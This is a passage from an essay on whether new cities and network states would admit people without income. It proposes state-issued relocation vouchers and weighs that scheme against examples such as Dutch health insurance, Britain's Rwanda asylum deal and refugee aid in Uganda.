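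New cities could matter most as a refuge. Someone whose government provides neither clinics nor safety might gladly give up a vote to get both, especially if elections at home are a sham. Critics rightly object that these cities offer weak political rights, though this matters less to people who have none now. Selective entry is a more serious problem, because cities that charge for admission don't help people who can't pay.

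A network state might have one reason to admit people whose labor is no longer needed. Srinivasan wants each community to publish a running count of its members, income and land to persuade other states to recognize it, and these people would add to the membership, just as they could have helped an American territory become a state. But they would lower the average income, and a founder could count them as online members without giving them anywhere to live.

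In *Anarchist Automation*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) proposes communities that people are free to leave and that guarantee every member a minimum standard of living, whether or not they can contribute. He rejects designs based on cryptocurrencies because he thinks they would give the wealthy power over everyone else. His guarantee would protect people who were already members, but its cost would give a community another reason to turn away poor applicants.

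### Paying a city to take people in

A home state could give cities a reason to admit people without money by issuing its citizens vouchers that whichever city they chose could redeem for payment. The vouchers would replace the dividend income that Tiebout assumed everyone had.

In the earlier example, each resident costs the town 5,000 a year in services. Suppose housing and feeding someone with no income costs another 10,000. A voucher worth 18,000 would cover both and leave 3,000 toward the town's fixed costs. If 1,000 people arrived with vouchers, the original 1,000 residents would see their bills fall from 15,000 to 12,000 each. The home state would save money too if it had been spending 20,000 a year on each person who left.

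The town would still prefer healthy people, because someone who needed an extra 10,000 a year in medical care would cost it more than the voucher paid. The Netherlands addresses a similar problem in private health insurance by requiring insurers to accept every applicant for basic coverage and compensating those with sicker customers. A voucher system could do the same for cities.

Money alone might not persuade a city to accept people it dislikes. In a 2018 Urban Institute study, 76 percent of landlords in Los Angeles refused tenants with government housing vouchers, compared with 15 percent in Washington, D.C., where such refusals were illegal.

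The home state might also underpay people once they had left. Britain pays state pensions to people who retire to Australia or Canada but does not raise them each year as it does at home. Until 2024, Britons lost their vote after 15 years abroad. Voucher holders would be safer if they could keep voting at home and the money came from a fund that politicians could not easily cut.

Citizens would also need the right to refuse to go. In 2022 Britain agreed to pay Rwanda to take asylum seekers who had reached Britain, most of whom did not want to move there. It paid £290 million, and four volunteers went before a new government canceled the plan in 2024. A state that regarded its idle citizens only as a cost could use vouchers in the same way.

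A government that already neglected these citizens would have no reason to buy them vouchers. If it spent only 1,000 a year on each, a voucher would cost it 17,000 more than leaving them where they were. Richer countries or charities would have to pay instead, and they could stop at any time. Uganda lets refugees work and gives many of them land, but it relies heavily on foreign donors to support them. When donations fell in 2025, the World Food Programme stopped food aid to about a million refugees there.
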